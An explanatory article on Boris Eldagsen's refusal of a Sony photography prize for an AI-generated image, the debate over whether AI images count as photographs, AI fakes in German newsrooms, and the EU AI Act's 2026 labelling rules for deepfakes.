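# Boris Eldagsen on labelling AI images, trust in news pictures and the future of photography

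## Who is Boris Eldagsen, and how did a refused prize lead to public advocacy?

Boris Eldagsen, born in Pirmasens in 1970, is a German artist who lives in Berlin. He worked with photography and video for about three decades and has worked mainly with AI-generated images since 2022. He became famous outside the art world in April 2023, when he turned down a Sony World Photography Award because he had made the winning picture with an AI model. Since then he has argued in public that AI images are not photographs and that publishers should label them to protect news photography and democratic debate. He also earns money teaching people to make AI images, so he has a stake in the technology.

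Eldagsen studied photography and visual arts in Mainz, spent time at art schools in Prague and Hyderabad, and also studied philosophy. He defends photojournalism, but his own photographs were never reportage. In his biography, he describes going out at night with minimal equipment and turning whatever he found in front of the camera into a symbol of the unconscious mind. He told Alasdair Foster in an interview that in thirty years of photographing he had never documented what was in front of his lens (Foster, 2023, *Boris Eldagsen*).

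In 2022, the French photographer David Fathi told Eldagsen about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and Eldagsen was hooked. He also had practical reasons for moving to AI. In Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), he recalled that his commercial jobs had disappeared after the pandemic and his art career had not really taken off. In January 2023 he decided to commit entirely to AI.

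### Image generators, prompts and promptography

An image generator is an AI model that produces pictures from text or other images. Its developers train it on a vast number of images, adjusting the model until it encodes which visual patterns go with which words. The user gives it a prompt, an instruction such as "a pizza painted by Van Gogh", and the generator returns a new picture, usually in several versions. Eldagsen compares this to a child who has seen many chairs and can then draw one that matches none of them. He explained to Foster that the generator does not paste together fragments from a database.

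A prompt can also contain images, which the generator varies or blends. Two other techniques, inpainting and outpainting, matter for the prize picture. In inpainting, the user erases part of an image and describes what should fill the gap. In outpainting, the user adds empty space beyond the edge of the frame, and the generator continues the scene into it.

Eldagsen promotes the word "promptography" for pictures that people make by prompting an AI model. The term distinguishes them from photography, which starts with light from real things, and it also covers results that look like drawings, paintings or 3D models.

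In *Sony World Photography Awards 2023*, a web page he kept updating that spring, Eldagsen (2023) credited the term "promptography" to the Peruvian photographer Christian Vinces, who had suggested it on Facebook a few days after the refusal. The two then found that it already existed as a hashtag. Others had proposed "syntography", but Eldagsen objected that this left out the role of text and, because he grew up in the 1970s, reminded him of synthetic clothes.

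### The picture and the prize

"Pseudomnesia | The Electrician" looks like a portrait from the 1940s. An older woman half hides behind a younger one, and a man's hand reaches in from outside the frame. Neither woman existed, and the series title, "Pseudomnesia", means "fake memory". Eldagsen had been collecting photographs from that decade at flea markets and on eBay, and wanted to see whether AI could re-create their look. He made the picture with DALL-E 2 in the late summer of 2022. In Scientific American's *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*, he described the method as text prompts, inpainting and outpainting, repeated until he liked the result, which by his count took twenty stages.

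In December 2022 he entered it in the Creative category of the Sony awards' Open competition, which honours single images. The rules allowed "any device", and he sent only the picture and its title. He did the same with two other competitions and reached the final round in all three. By his account, the real photographs he had entered in earlier years never made a shortlist. He told Foster that he wanted "to hack the system" and see how far he could get.

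Whether Eldagsen misled anyone depends on the dates, and he has published a detailed chronology. In January 2023 the organisers shortlisted him and asked for a high-resolution file and the picture's publication history. On 2 March they told him he had won. He writes that he had not yet told them the image was AI-generated, though he thinks a look at his website or Instagram would have made it obvious. On 3 March he explained his work with AI generators in a long email and proposed a panel discussion. Four days later the organisers replied that he could keep the award, but they did not respond to the proposal.

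The public announcement followed on 14 March, and journalists began asking what kind of picture this was. According to Eldagsen, the awards' press officer then wrote to him that the only information available was the name of the series. Eldagsen sent a full statement about how he had made the picture. The press officer sent people who asked a general quotation about photography as an evolving medium from the head of the World Photography Organisation, which runs the awards. My Modern Met's *Photographer Admits His Award-Winning Photo Is AI-Generated and Rejects Prize* supports part of this account, confirming that the material the magazine received described the picture only as "From the series Pseudomnesia".

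The organisers responded in April, after the refusal. *The camera never lies?* (Seymour, 2023), an article for The Art Newspaper, quotes their statement at length. They said that before the announcement Eldagsen had confirmed the "co-creation" of the image using AI and had stressed how heavily it relied on his photographic knowledge. The Creative category welcomed everything from cyanotypes (an early blue-toned printing process) to "cutting-edge digital practices", so they had accepted the picture based on that correspondence and the assurances every entrant gives. They had been looking forward to a discussion and were preparing questions for a Q&A on their website. But they said his later statement showed "deliberate attempts at misleading us", and they no longer felt able to have a constructive dialogue with him. They told the BBC that he had misled them about the extent of the AI involved,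 in a report republished by Fiji's FBC News as *Sony World Photography Award 2023* (2023).

The organisers' statement quotes a line that also appears in Eldagsen's email of 3 March, so they knew about the AI well before they announced the winner. The two sides still disagree about what the jury knew. A spokesperson told Seymour that the judging panel knew about the AI when it awarded the prize. That is hard to reconcile with Eldagsen's dates, because he says he told the organisers only after they had told him he had won. The panel for the Open competition was one man, Eric Schlosser, art director of the Tbilisi Art Fair. He may have recognised the image as AI-generated, or he may have confirmed his choice after 3 March, but neither side's account settles it. Eldagsen (2024), in *Award-winning photographer Boris Eldagsen refused the Sony World Photography Award*, wrote that he suspects the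 judges lacked the experience to recognise an AI image, and acknowledged that they claim otherwise.

His own accounts are not quite consistent either. Gulf News reported him as saying that he had been open about the work from the start, which is true only if the start means the day after he learned he had won. In the Falmouth University interview that July, he said he learned of the win in mid-February. The dated chronology is more reliable, since he compiled it in April with the emails in front of him. On that record, the charge of misleading has some basis for the months from December to early March, when he deliberately stayed silent to run his test, but very little for the weeks afterwards. The organisers seem to have reconsidered the charge themselves. *Photography award winner admits image was AI-generated* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, reported that on 18 April they sent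 the news agency AFP an edited statement without the accusation.

Eldagsen wanted two things from them: a public discussion about AI and photography, and separate competitions for AI-generated images. He says he proposed the discussion three times. After the third attempt, on 21 March, they offered him the Q&A, and on 4 April an editor promised questions within days, but none came. He had already called for separate competitions on the day of the announcement. He told My Modern Met that contests should open a new category for "AI photography", a term he otherwise asks people to avoid. He also said that entrants to photography contests should have to prove their pictures are photographs, for instance with RAW files, which contain the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor.

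On 13 April, at the ceremony in London, he walked on stage without an invitation to speak and refused the prize. He said he had applied "as a cheeky monkey" to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images, and that they were not. He said AI images and photographs should not compete in such an award because they are different things. He called for a debate on whether the umbrella of photography was large enough to include AI images.

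The organisers suspected that Eldagsen had meant to refuse the award all along. I think the record suggests otherwise, or at least does not show a plan. On 14 March he said he was "very happy" to have won, and according to My Modern Met, he decided to refuse during the three weeks he spent waiting for the questions. He has also said that he offered to let the organisers disqualify him, though the passages he has published from the email of 3 March contain only the proposal for a panel.

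By the next day his picture had gone from the awards' website and from the exhibition at Somerset House. For several days the story spread mainly on social media through photographers, some of whom translated his statement. Newspapers and broadcasters in many countries reported it on 17 and 18 April, though Eldagsen had expected only a week of talk among European photographers.

### The same trick in reverse

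A year later the photographer and writer Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI-generated category of the 1839 Awards, a new photography competition. He had taken the picture, "Flamingone", in Aruba in 2022. It shows a flamingo scratching its belly with its neck tucked so far down that the bird looks headless. In CBS News' *A real photo took two honors in an AI competition*, Astray said he wanted to reverse the story of the Sony case.

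The jury, which according to Artnet News included people from The New York Times, Getty Images and the Centre Pompidou, gave the picture third place in the AI category. The public gave it the People's Vote Award. Astray heard of his success on 11 June 2024 and told the organisers that the picture was a real photograph. They took it well, but had disqualified him by the following day. Lily Fierman, a co-founder of the company behind the awards, told CBS News that nobody there had expected anyone to cheat by entering a real photograph, and that the picture was "just surreal enough" to pass for AI. The competition then added a note that the AI category accepts only images created by AI.

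Both contests were vulnerable because they relied on entrants to say honestly how they had made their pictures, and in both cases it was the entrant who revealed the truth. Fierman's remark also suggests that the flamingo's category led jurors to expect an AI image, so they read an odd photograph as one.

Neither episode, though, tested whether experts can tell generated pictures from real ones. Nobody had asked the juries to do that, and two successful pranks don't show how many others failed. It is not even certain that the judge in the Sony case was fooled. Eldagsen told Scientific American that the fingers, and a shift in colour where he had extended the frame, could show a practised eye that the picture was generated. Journalists asked about its origin as soon as the organisers published it, although some may already have known his work.

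Astray (2024) wrote that a win would prove that nature and its human interpreters can still beat the machine. Third place in one contest cannot prove that, especially since the jury ranked other entries in the AI category above his. By the same logic, Eldagsen's prize a year earlier would have proved the opposite.

### Where he has argued since

Eldagsen was already speaking publicly about AI images before he refused the prize. He had talked about them at photopia, a photography fair in Hamburg, and discussed them again in November 2022 in Die Bildbeschaffer's *Interview on AI in Photography* (2022), for an audience that sources pictures professionally. By the end of that year he was giving workshops. In his email of 3 March he introduced himself to the Sony organisers as an AI expert in the Deutscher Fotorat. The prize brought him an audience far beyond the German photography scene and widened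 his subject. He told Falmouth University that the debate turned out to be about democracy and disinformation as well as art.

The Deutscher Fotorat, or German Photo Council, is the umbrella body of Germany's photography associations and institutions. It has more than thirty members according to Eldagsen's biography, and more than forty according to his profile on a film festival website. He helped found its working group on AI, which he joined as head of digital at a member body, the Deutsche Fotografische Akademie. In the group, associations with quite different members work out what AI means for all of them. The council published a joint position on copyright, training data and the credibility of news pictures in the same month that Eldagsen refused the prize. *Positionsbestimmung zu KI-Bildgeneratoren* (2023) also insists on a clear line between AI images and photographs. The council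 is the only one of his platforms that addresses lawmakers and publishers directly, and he speaks there as one member among many.

Since February 2025 he has also produced the council's podcast, "Photonen und Pixel" (photons and pixels). His co-host is Jürgen Scriba, a media artist with a doctorate in physics and a former science editor at the magazines Focus and Der Spiegel. Scriba leads the working group, now named "Technischer Fortschritt" (technical progress). Episodes appear roughly monthly and typically open with the hosts comparing new image and video models, often after trying them out, before guests join. The notes to the Deutscher Fotorat's *Photonen und Pixel* (2025) show the range of topics. In March 2026 the hosts discussed an AI-generated clip that the German broadcaster ZDF had used in a news report with the generator's logo still visible. The April guests included the head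 of the legal department at VG Bild-Kunst, which collects royalties for visual artists, and the discussion covered how photographers might be paid for the use of their work in AI training. In May the hosts returned to photo competitions and discussed recent cases in which juries and the public had struggled to tell photographs from synthetic images.

The podcast is in German and is for listeners with some interest in the trade. The working group also uses it to explain new law to photographers. Two members of the group and a lawyer from a photographers' association were the guests on a special episode about the EU's labelling rules, which DGPh announced in *KI-Podcast Special und Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU*.

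Eldagsen also reaches a wider audience through talks, including at TEDx, the locally organised offshoot of TED, and at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society whose audience comes more for the politics of technology than for pictures. At Medientage München he spoke to the media industry, whose handling of images he most wants to change. The University of Pittsburgh's *Boris Eldagsen* announced an event whose hosts quoted his call for a discussion about what should count as photography and offered to hold it. He has also made his case in exhibitions, including "RIVALS" in Berlin, which he curated on the difference between photography and promptography. In 2025 he sat on the jury of the Ars Electronica award in Linz, having started his advocacy as a competition entrant.

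## Why does Eldagsen say AI images are not photographs, and what does that mean for news pictures?

For Eldagsen, the way a picture comes into being decides what kind of picture it is. He made the case most fully in April 2026, in an article with Miles Astray, who had photographed the apparently headless flamingo. Eldagsen and Astray (2026), in *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta’s Algorithmic Photography*, write in separate passages, and Eldagsen's passages contain an argument in four steps:

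1. A photograph begins with light that bounces off a real thing and hits a sensor or film.
2. A generated image begins with statistical inference. A computer calculates what a plausible picture would look like, using patterns from millions of earlier pictures.
3. The results can look identical on a screen.
4. So an image's credibility cannot rest on its appearance. It has to rest on who made the image, how, and who answers for it.

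Light matters because it makes a photograph depend on the scene in front of the camera. If the flamingo in Aruba had raised its head, Astray's photograph would have shown the head. Nothing a particular bird did that day could have changed an AI-generated flamingo in the same way. Photographers frame, select and edit, as Eldagsen admits, but the scene still limits what their pictures can show.

Eldagsen told Bisson, in *RIVALS*, that his own Sony entry and Astray's prank had shown that AI images and photographs can look identical. Research offers better evidence than the two contests. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) describes a web test in which people sort twenty images into real and generated, and cites earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research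 on portraits. In one experiment it describes, participants took AI-generated White faces for human more often than they did real faces, and those who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. These studies concern ordinary viewers who have only the picture to go on, whereas a picture editor can zoom in, read the file's metadata and phone the photographer.

### Latent space

Eldagsen also thinks that AI images belong to a new medium, latent space, and that Fontcuberta misses this because he only considers output that resembles photographs.

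An autoencoder, a simple kind of neural network, shows what the term means. As a writer in the journal Glass Bead explains, one part of the network reduces a media file, such as a picture of a face, to a short list of numbers. Another part then rebuilds the file as closely as it can from the list alone. The network learns by trial and error to make better copies, but some detail is always lost because there are far more possible files than possible short lists.

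Each list of numbers works like a set of coordinates, and all the possible coordinates together make up the latent space. Similar pictures tend to have coordinates that are close together. The network can also turn coordinates that match no training picture into a new picture, which makes it useful for generating images. Today's image generators are more elaborate and use the prompt to steer towards a suitable region of the space.

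Developers can train a model on several media at once, so that text, sound and images all become coordinates of this sort. Eldagsen therefore calls latent space a "meta-medium", in which a melody can turn into an image and a sketch into a sculpture. Users move around in it with prompts, so promptography, as he defines it, covers text, sound and video as well as pictures.

Eldagsen's description is loose in places. He writes that latent space consists of the training data, but a model mainly keeps patterns learned from the data, which is close to what he told Foster in 2023. Each model also has its own latent space and can convert only between the media its developers trained it to handle. This doesn't weaken his main point that a picture calculated this way has no particular scene behind it.

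### Fontcuberta's lemon tree

Joan Fontcuberta is a Spanish conceptual artist and photographer whose book *Immagini Latenti* appeared in Italy in March 2026. Its last chapter discusses both competition pranks. His critics chose the excerpts they respond to and translated them with AI tools, so some nuance may be missing.

Fontcuberta accepts that cameras and generators work differently, but he would still call generated images "algorithmic photography". He compares photography to a lemon tree that began to bear oranges after twenty-five years, probably because someone had once grafted lemon and orange together. He argues that no other word has caught on, and that adding an adjective worked perfectly well when digital cameras arrived. Astray answers that digital cameras still captured light and only stored it differently. Eldagsen objects that, by Fontcuberta's logic, a photorealistic painting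 would be "acrylic photography".

Neither reply proves that the name is wrong. People name things as they like, and Eldagsen has said "AI photography" himself. But the replies do show a problem with using the name for news pictures. Readers take the word "photograph" under a news picture to mean that somebody pointed a camera at the event, and they could no longer assume this if the word also covered AI images.

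Fontcuberta also argues that because generators learned from billions of photographs, their output carries "photographic DNA" and could count as second-generation photography. Eldagsen replies that AI images have the look of photographs but not their physical link to an event. Astray adds that, by Fontcuberta's reasoning, a photograph of a painting would be a second-generation painting, and so would a Van Gogh print from a gift shop.

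Eldagsen is closer to Fontcuberta here than the article's tone suggests. In an essay for Liwan in Qatar, he called photography and promptography half-siblings that share some of their genes. Both men accept that the two are related, but they disagree about how much it matters that AI images lack a link to an event. This may not matter much in a gallery, but it does when the image accompanies news of a missile strike.

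Fontcuberta and Eldagsen also disagree on a smaller point. Fontcuberta quotes the critic Roland Barthes as writing that every photograph awaits a text, and says AI has reversed this because the text now produces the photograph. Eldagsen points out that a caption settles the meaning of a picture that already exists, while a prompt instructs a probabilistic system and need not be text at all.

Eldagsen and Fontcuberta disagree most about doubt. Fontcuberta told readers of The Brooklyn Rail (2024) that trust in photographic evidence had been "an act of faith" and that AI was taking off the blindfold. In the book, he suggests that people should perhaps be grateful for generated images because they remind everyone to doubt. He also asks whether World Press Photo, the best-known photojournalism competition, still makes sense. Eldagsen calls it a half-truth that every image is a fiction. He writes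 that some doubt is productive, but too much disorients people and makes them easy to exploit.

In November 2023 World Press Photo said it would allow limited use of generative AI in its Open Format category, then dropped the plan after an outcry from photojournalists. Eldagsen told The Art Newspaper (2024) that the idea was "bullshit". Astray is calmer in his answer to Fontcuberta, saying that people still look at pictures in order to understand. He says they need to doubt more than before, but that critical thinking will not stop a flood of AI images unless there are also rules for institutions and companies.

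*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that simple lessons made people better at spotting generated images without making them worse at recognising real ones. This partly supports Fontcuberta, but he recommends doubting every image, whereas the participants learned to doubt the generated ones. Such lessons may soon become outdated if they depend on flaws that newer generators no longer produce.

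### Chatonsky's reply, and the politics of the models

A day after the article appeared, the French-Canadian artist Grégory Chatonsky published a reply that sided with Fontcuberta and went further. He argues that images were never proof. Publishers, museums and agencies managed a consensus about which ones to believe, and AI has exposed this. He thinks contrasting light with code misdescribes how images are generated, which he sees as navigation through latent space. He considers photographs and generated images so different in nature that he sees no point in arguing about names. The real question for him is who controls the models. A few companies choose the training data and decide which kinds of picture their systems will produce, and the public cannot see how. He wants many competing latent spaces, and collective ownership of the computing power needed to build them.

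Eldagsen answered that Chatonsky kept changing the subject. He argued that if photographs and generated images differ so deeply, that is a reason to give them different names. He also corrected an attribution, pointing out that it was Astray who said photography is written with light and AI imagery with code. Eldagsen speaks as an AI artist and Astray as a photographer, and Astray replied to Chatonsky in his own essay. Eldagsen largely agrees with Chatonsky about the power of the AI companies, but he thinks this is a parallel argument, and that institutions, though flawed, remain one of the few counterweights to corporate power.

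Eldagsen is right that ownership has no bearing on whether a model's output is a photograph. But he also agreed, almost in passing, that photography has never been proof, so his position depends on the difference between proof and evidence. Courts hear witnesses, even though they can be mistaken, because testimony makes some versions of events more likely than others. A photograph can likewise be evidence without being proof. Chatonsky's low opinion of institutions is a more serious problem for Eldagsen, whose remedy depends on them.

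### A real Polaroid of an unreal scene

Eldagsen had already made a work that tests his own theory. "TRAP", from his series *THIS IS NOT PHOTOGRAPHY* (2025), has two parts. One is a large AI image disguised as a film negative, with sprocket holes and grain. The other is a Polaroid that Eldagsen exposed in a real Polaroid Land Camera, showing a fragment of the AI scene. He comments, "The camera verifies nothing."

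The Polaroid passes the light test because light from a real object went through a lens and changed the film. But that object was itself a picture, presumably a print or a screen, and the scene in it never took place. So something can be a photograph without being evidence of what it seems to show. The Polaroid is decent evidence that an AI image was in front of a camera, but a viewer couldn't learn more than that by examining the film.

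Eldagsen's appeal to accountability solves part of this problem. Once he says what he pointed the camera at, the Polaroid misleads nobody. A reporter who vouches for a picture's place and date, and who may lose their job if either is false, gives viewers a reason to believe it that the film cannot. But viewers must then trust a person, who can lie or be wrong, so Eldagsen claims too much when he writes that the image is no longer proof and that the process is. Signed data in the file has the same limit. Paul Melcher, a veteran of the picture-agency business, points out in Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* that such data can prove which camera a picture came from, but not that the scene was real or the caption true.

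Light matters because it records details in a photograph that other people can check, whereas a newspaper can vouch for a drawing too. These details include shadows, shop signs and weather that the photographer did not choose, and an investigator can compare them with other pictures of the same place. In a generated image, such details are invented.

AI "enhancement" can distort what a real photograph shows. In March 2026, the news agency AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (The Express Tribune, 2026) described authentic war pictures that AI tools had subtly altered. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gave an example from a different event, a grainy frame from a real video of a shooting. The man in it, named Pretti, was holding a phone, but some social media users saw a weapon in the AI-treated version. Eldagsen wants institutions to separate enhancement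 from invention, but here the software did both to an image originally made with light.

### Fakes in the newsroom

On news pictures, Eldagsen warns that public debate needs visual evidence. If every image is equally suspect, he writes, the burden of proof shifts in favour of the powerful and against those who try to hold them to account. Both fakes that get into the news and people who dismiss real pictures can cause this.

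German newsrooms ran fakes in early 2026. On 15 February "heute journal", the evening news programme of public broadcaster ZDF, showed a report about children's fear of raids by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In one clip, officers appeared to separate a mother from her children. The clip was made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and Sora's watermark was plainly visible. Another clip was real, but it showed police in Florida leading away a minor in 2022. According to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*, that teenager had threatened a school shooting.

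ZDF at first blamed a technical error, saying that a label had gone missing when staff transferred the report, according to heise online's *ZDF*. It apologised two days after the broadcast and recalled the correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, from New York that Friday. The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026) adds that AFP's fact-checkers had found ZDF using another AI image in January, which supposedly showed Nicolás Maduro after his capture.

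Nobody needed forensic skill to spot the Sora clip, because the logo was in the picture. The Florida clip would pass Eldagsen's light test. ZDF failed to check where the clips came from and what they showed. The case is good evidence for his view that newsrooms have to secure the process, but it doesn't show that viewers can't see the difference.

In March, fakes reached newsrooms through trusted suppliers. An Iranian agency, SalamPix, sent pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to the databases of several German agencies, and from there they reached Der Spiegel and others. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *Fact check* that the Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures, and that their employer, the broadcaster DW, found it had used SalamPix material too. Der Spiegel had five pictures examined. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images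 made with AI end up in major German media*, three were probably AI-generated, a fourth showed traces of an AI tool, and the fifth showed no sign of AI. An Iranian photographer admitted submitting pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them.

This case is awkward for a theory that relies on process, because known suppliers vouched for the pictures at every stage. German case law even lets publishers rely on recognised agencies without checking each item, provided they have no concrete reason for doubt. Some such arrangement is unavoidable, since DW receives an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, the kind of flood Chatonsky says institutions never mastered. The same network also caught the fakes, after a tip from the Belgian agency Belga and forensic checks at ANP. Once DW's journalists had a reason to look, they zoomed in and found lettering that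 belonged to no language and a gunman in mismatched shoes.

The German picture agencies' association, the BVPA, responded on 24 June 2026 with a position paper, *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern*. The association acknowledges that manipulated or AI-generated pictures have reached journalism in isolated cases, and says nobody can guarantee the authenticity of every image. It says agencies should check origin, metadata and plausibility, while picture desks decide what to publish. It adds that customers who want stricter checks must be prepared to pay for them.

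The BVPA is realistic about the limits of checking, but it also has members to protect. Kaptur reports that some German magazines have begun asking agencies to accept full liability for any fake that gets through. Melcher opposes this and defends shared responsibility, because it gives everyone in the chain a reason to check. In the SalamPix case, however, shared responsibility seems to have led everyone to assume that someone else had checked. Eldagsen wants someone to be accountable for an image, and the BVPA paper leaves open who that is when several companies have handled it.

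Melcher cites a 2026 survey of 534 people in the picture trade by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover and former chair of the agencies' association. Of the media outlets surveyed, 23.6 percent said they had published AI-generated content unintentionally, up from 18.6 percent a year earlier. The figure can include only outlets that discovered their mistake. Doctored news pictures are much older than AI. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards got a missile photograph with an added rocket onto front pages around the world.

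### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The other half of Eldagsen's warning is known as the "liar's dividend", the advantage guilty people gain when they can plausibly call genuine evidence fake. During the Iran war, President Trump called AI Iran's "disinformation weapon" and accused Western media, without evidence, of coordinating closely with Tehran. The head of the US broadcasting regulator threatened broadcasters' licences over their war coverage, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. This fits Eldagsen's fear that general suspicion helps the powerful, although many fakes really were circulating and the report mentions no genuine picture that Trump disputed.

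In an online experiment reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people one of two real videos of American politicians slurring their speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.4 or 4.1 out of 7, depending on the politician, compared with about 3 among those who read an apology. The false statement also made people more inclined to think that the video was manipulated.

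The effect is large, but the lie was compared with an apology for being drunk at work, which is easy to outperform, and the researchers did not test silence or a plain denial. The lie raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points overall, but the researchers attribute only 0.20 of that to people believing the video was fake. The lie had no direct effect on trust in the media, though people who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media somewhat less. Most participants were students, and the politicians were foreigners they were unlikely to know.

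Earlier American research was more reassuring about video. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes five studies, conducted between 2020 and 2022 with more than 15,000 adults, that used real political scandals. According to Grohmann and colleagues, politicians gained support by calling a written report disinformation, but the tactic was mostly ineffective against video. Generators have improved enormously since then, so the tactic may now work better against video. The German result would fit that, but the studies differ too much in design to establish a trend.

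The Americans also tested fact-checking as a remedy. According to *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a short summary of their work, it can wipe out the liar's gains. That favours Eldagsen's view over Fontcuberta's, because a fact-checker needs some record of where a video came from, and general doubt doesn't provide one.

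## What labelling does Eldagsen call for, and how does it compare with the law?

Eldagsen has called for labels since 2023, but he has used the word both for a mark identifying AI images and for a mark confirming that somebody has checked a photograph. A mark on AI images depends on the honesty of the people who make them, since a forger will leave it off. A mark on checked photographs is harder to abuse, but a bystander's genuine phone video may look suspect without one.

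In April 2023, Eldagsen proposed labelling photographs that had been checked. Detrow had asked him in an interview for the American radio network NPR how to deal with misinformation. Eldagsen wanted "some kind of labeling" and described fact-checking, with a sign to show that photo editors had examined a picture. He said people could know that the picture showed something that had happened only if this was done. As an example of the danger, he gave the AI image of Pope Francis in a luxury puffer jacket, which he said took twenty seconds to make.

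In a March 2025 interview with the Hungarian magazine Punkt, Eldagsen called for clear labels on AI images to prevent deception (Baki, 2025, *AI-generated images are not photography*). He also wanted "quality control" to establish whether a picture had been through AI processing. That would cover far more than generated images, because photographers now use AI for routine retouching. He did not say who would do the checking or how much processing would be too much.

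By April 2026 he had returned to the subject of authentic pictures. In his passages of the article he wrote with Astray, he names provenance, metadata, transparent sourcing and "editorial chains of custody", meaning a record of who handled a picture on its way to publication. He does not mention a visible label on AI images there.

Eldagsen doesn't ask for a legal duty to label images in any of these three texts. He says what "we need" and what institutions should build, but he names no regulator or penalty. The photographers' association FREELENS helped draft the EU's labelling code through the Deutscher Fotorat working group he belongs to, but that doesn't show that he personally wanted compulsory labels.

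### The photo council and a podcast guest

The Deutscher Fotorat was more specific in its joint position of April 2023. It asked the media to label pictures by origin, visibly and right beside the image, much as they already credit the photographer. This rule would cover both photographs and AI images, so readers wouldn't have to guess what a missing label means. The council also wanted newsrooms to verify authentic material and pass it on in a form that others could check. It supported open international standards for confirming how a camera made a picture and for logging every later edit.

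The council's demands of lawmakers were mainly about copyright and training data. For news pictures, it called for binding editorial guidelines and the resources to carry them out, because it thought declarations of intent would not be enough.

Christoph Behl, a guest on the Deutscher Fotorat's podcast in May 2026, proposed certifying what is real instead of labelling everything AI-generated, according to the episode notes. He suggested "trust zones", provenance data and verified authenticity. His company, It's Real, detects generated and manipulated images by combining signals such as texture, noise and symmetry, so he has a commercial interest in checking images.

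Behl's idea makes sense if most of the pictures people see end up involving AI, because they would learn very little from a label that appears on nearly everything. It resembles what Eldagsen described to NPR, but Eldagsen has also asked for labels on AI images, and Behl wants to move away from such labels.

### What the EU now requires

The EU takes the opposite approach to Behl. Article 50 of its AI Act requires marks on synthetic content and leaves certifying photographs to others. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must build machine-readable marks into the output. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026.

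The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the legal term "deepfake" to depictions of people, places and events that could plausibly exist or have existed. A picture of an invented woman in an invented kitchen can therefore be a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The test is whether the foreseeable audience, including any children or elderly people in it, would wrongly take the picture for authentic, regardless of whether the maker meant to deceive anyone. Photorealism makes this mistake more likely, but a photorealistic picture may still not be a deepfake if its audience doesn't expect authenticity.

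AI editing can also turn a photograph into a deepfake. Removing a passer-by or correcting colours usually won't, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that substantial changes to the background of a journalistic picture may mislead people. This partly meets Eldagsen's call for institutions to draw a line between enhancement and invention. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

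The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out what the label should look like. Its main element is the capital letters "AI". Deployers can use three free icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one to which they can add their own text. The label normally belongs in the picture itself, for instance in the top right corner, where people can see it without clicking. The drafters add that the label indicates artificial origin, not whether people can trust the content. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July.

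The labelling rules are looser for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The artist must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in an exhibition leaflet, on the ticket or at the entrance. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. The ordinary label applies if the audience may be unsure what kind of work it is looking at, or if the work also serves to inform.

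Under the Act, AI-written text needs no label if an editor reviews it and takes responsibility for it, but there is no such exception for pictures. In 2023 Eldagsen wanted a photo editor's approval to mark a picture as authentic, but under the Act a deepfake must be labelled even with that approval.

The Act also exempts purely personal use, which according to the European Commission includes deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. A hobbyist who made the picture of the Pope today for fun would not have to label it, even though Eldagsen used that picture to explain the danger.

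The provider of the image generator would still have to mark the hobbyist's file. That duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. Under the code, providers should combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. They must also let the public check for these marks for free, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Viewers can't see the marks, so a deployer can't rely on them in place of a label.

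Breaches of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, including self-employed photographers, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Publishers need not keep the label

FREELENS sees a basic flaw in these rules. Its guide for members, *Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU* (Schwelle and Urban, 2026), explains that a photographer who edits with AI is normally the deployer and must label any resulting deepfake. But the magazine that prints the picture has no duty under Article 50 to keep the label. Schwelle and Urban write that they pointed this out repeatedly during the EU's consultations.

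The European Commission says in its guidelines that companies which only distribute other people's AI content are not deployers, but it "strongly" encourages them to preserve the labels. A publisher becomes a deployer if its own staff generate or alter the picture, or if it controls how a contractor uses AI. Other rules may also require a label, including professional codes and, for very large online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act.

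The gap matters for cases like the Sora clip that ZDF broadcast in February. If a private person had made such a clip for fun, and a broadcaster showed it without generating or altering anything, neither would have to label it for viewers under Article 50, even under today's rules. The Iranian war pictures raise a different problem. The Act can apply to a foreign supplier that generates pictures professionally and expects them to appear in the EU, but not to the German agencies and magazines that merely pass them on, so the duty would fall on the party least likely to obey it.

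Labelling is difficult in practice even for honest photographers, because they have to label a picture before anyone first sees it. That normally means before they deliver it, when they don't yet know how the client will crop it. Schwelle and Urban suggest adding a border to the file to hold the label, and using a contract that requires the client to place the label correctly in the final layout. Their sample clauses also require the client to replace a label lost in cropping and to pay any fines caused by its own failures. Such a contract lets the photographer recover money from the client, but it doesn't remove the photographer's duty under the Act.

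In 2023 the Fotorat addressed its demand to the media, who decide what readers see beside a picture. The EU instead placed the duty at the point where images are generated.

### An illustration: one portrait in three places

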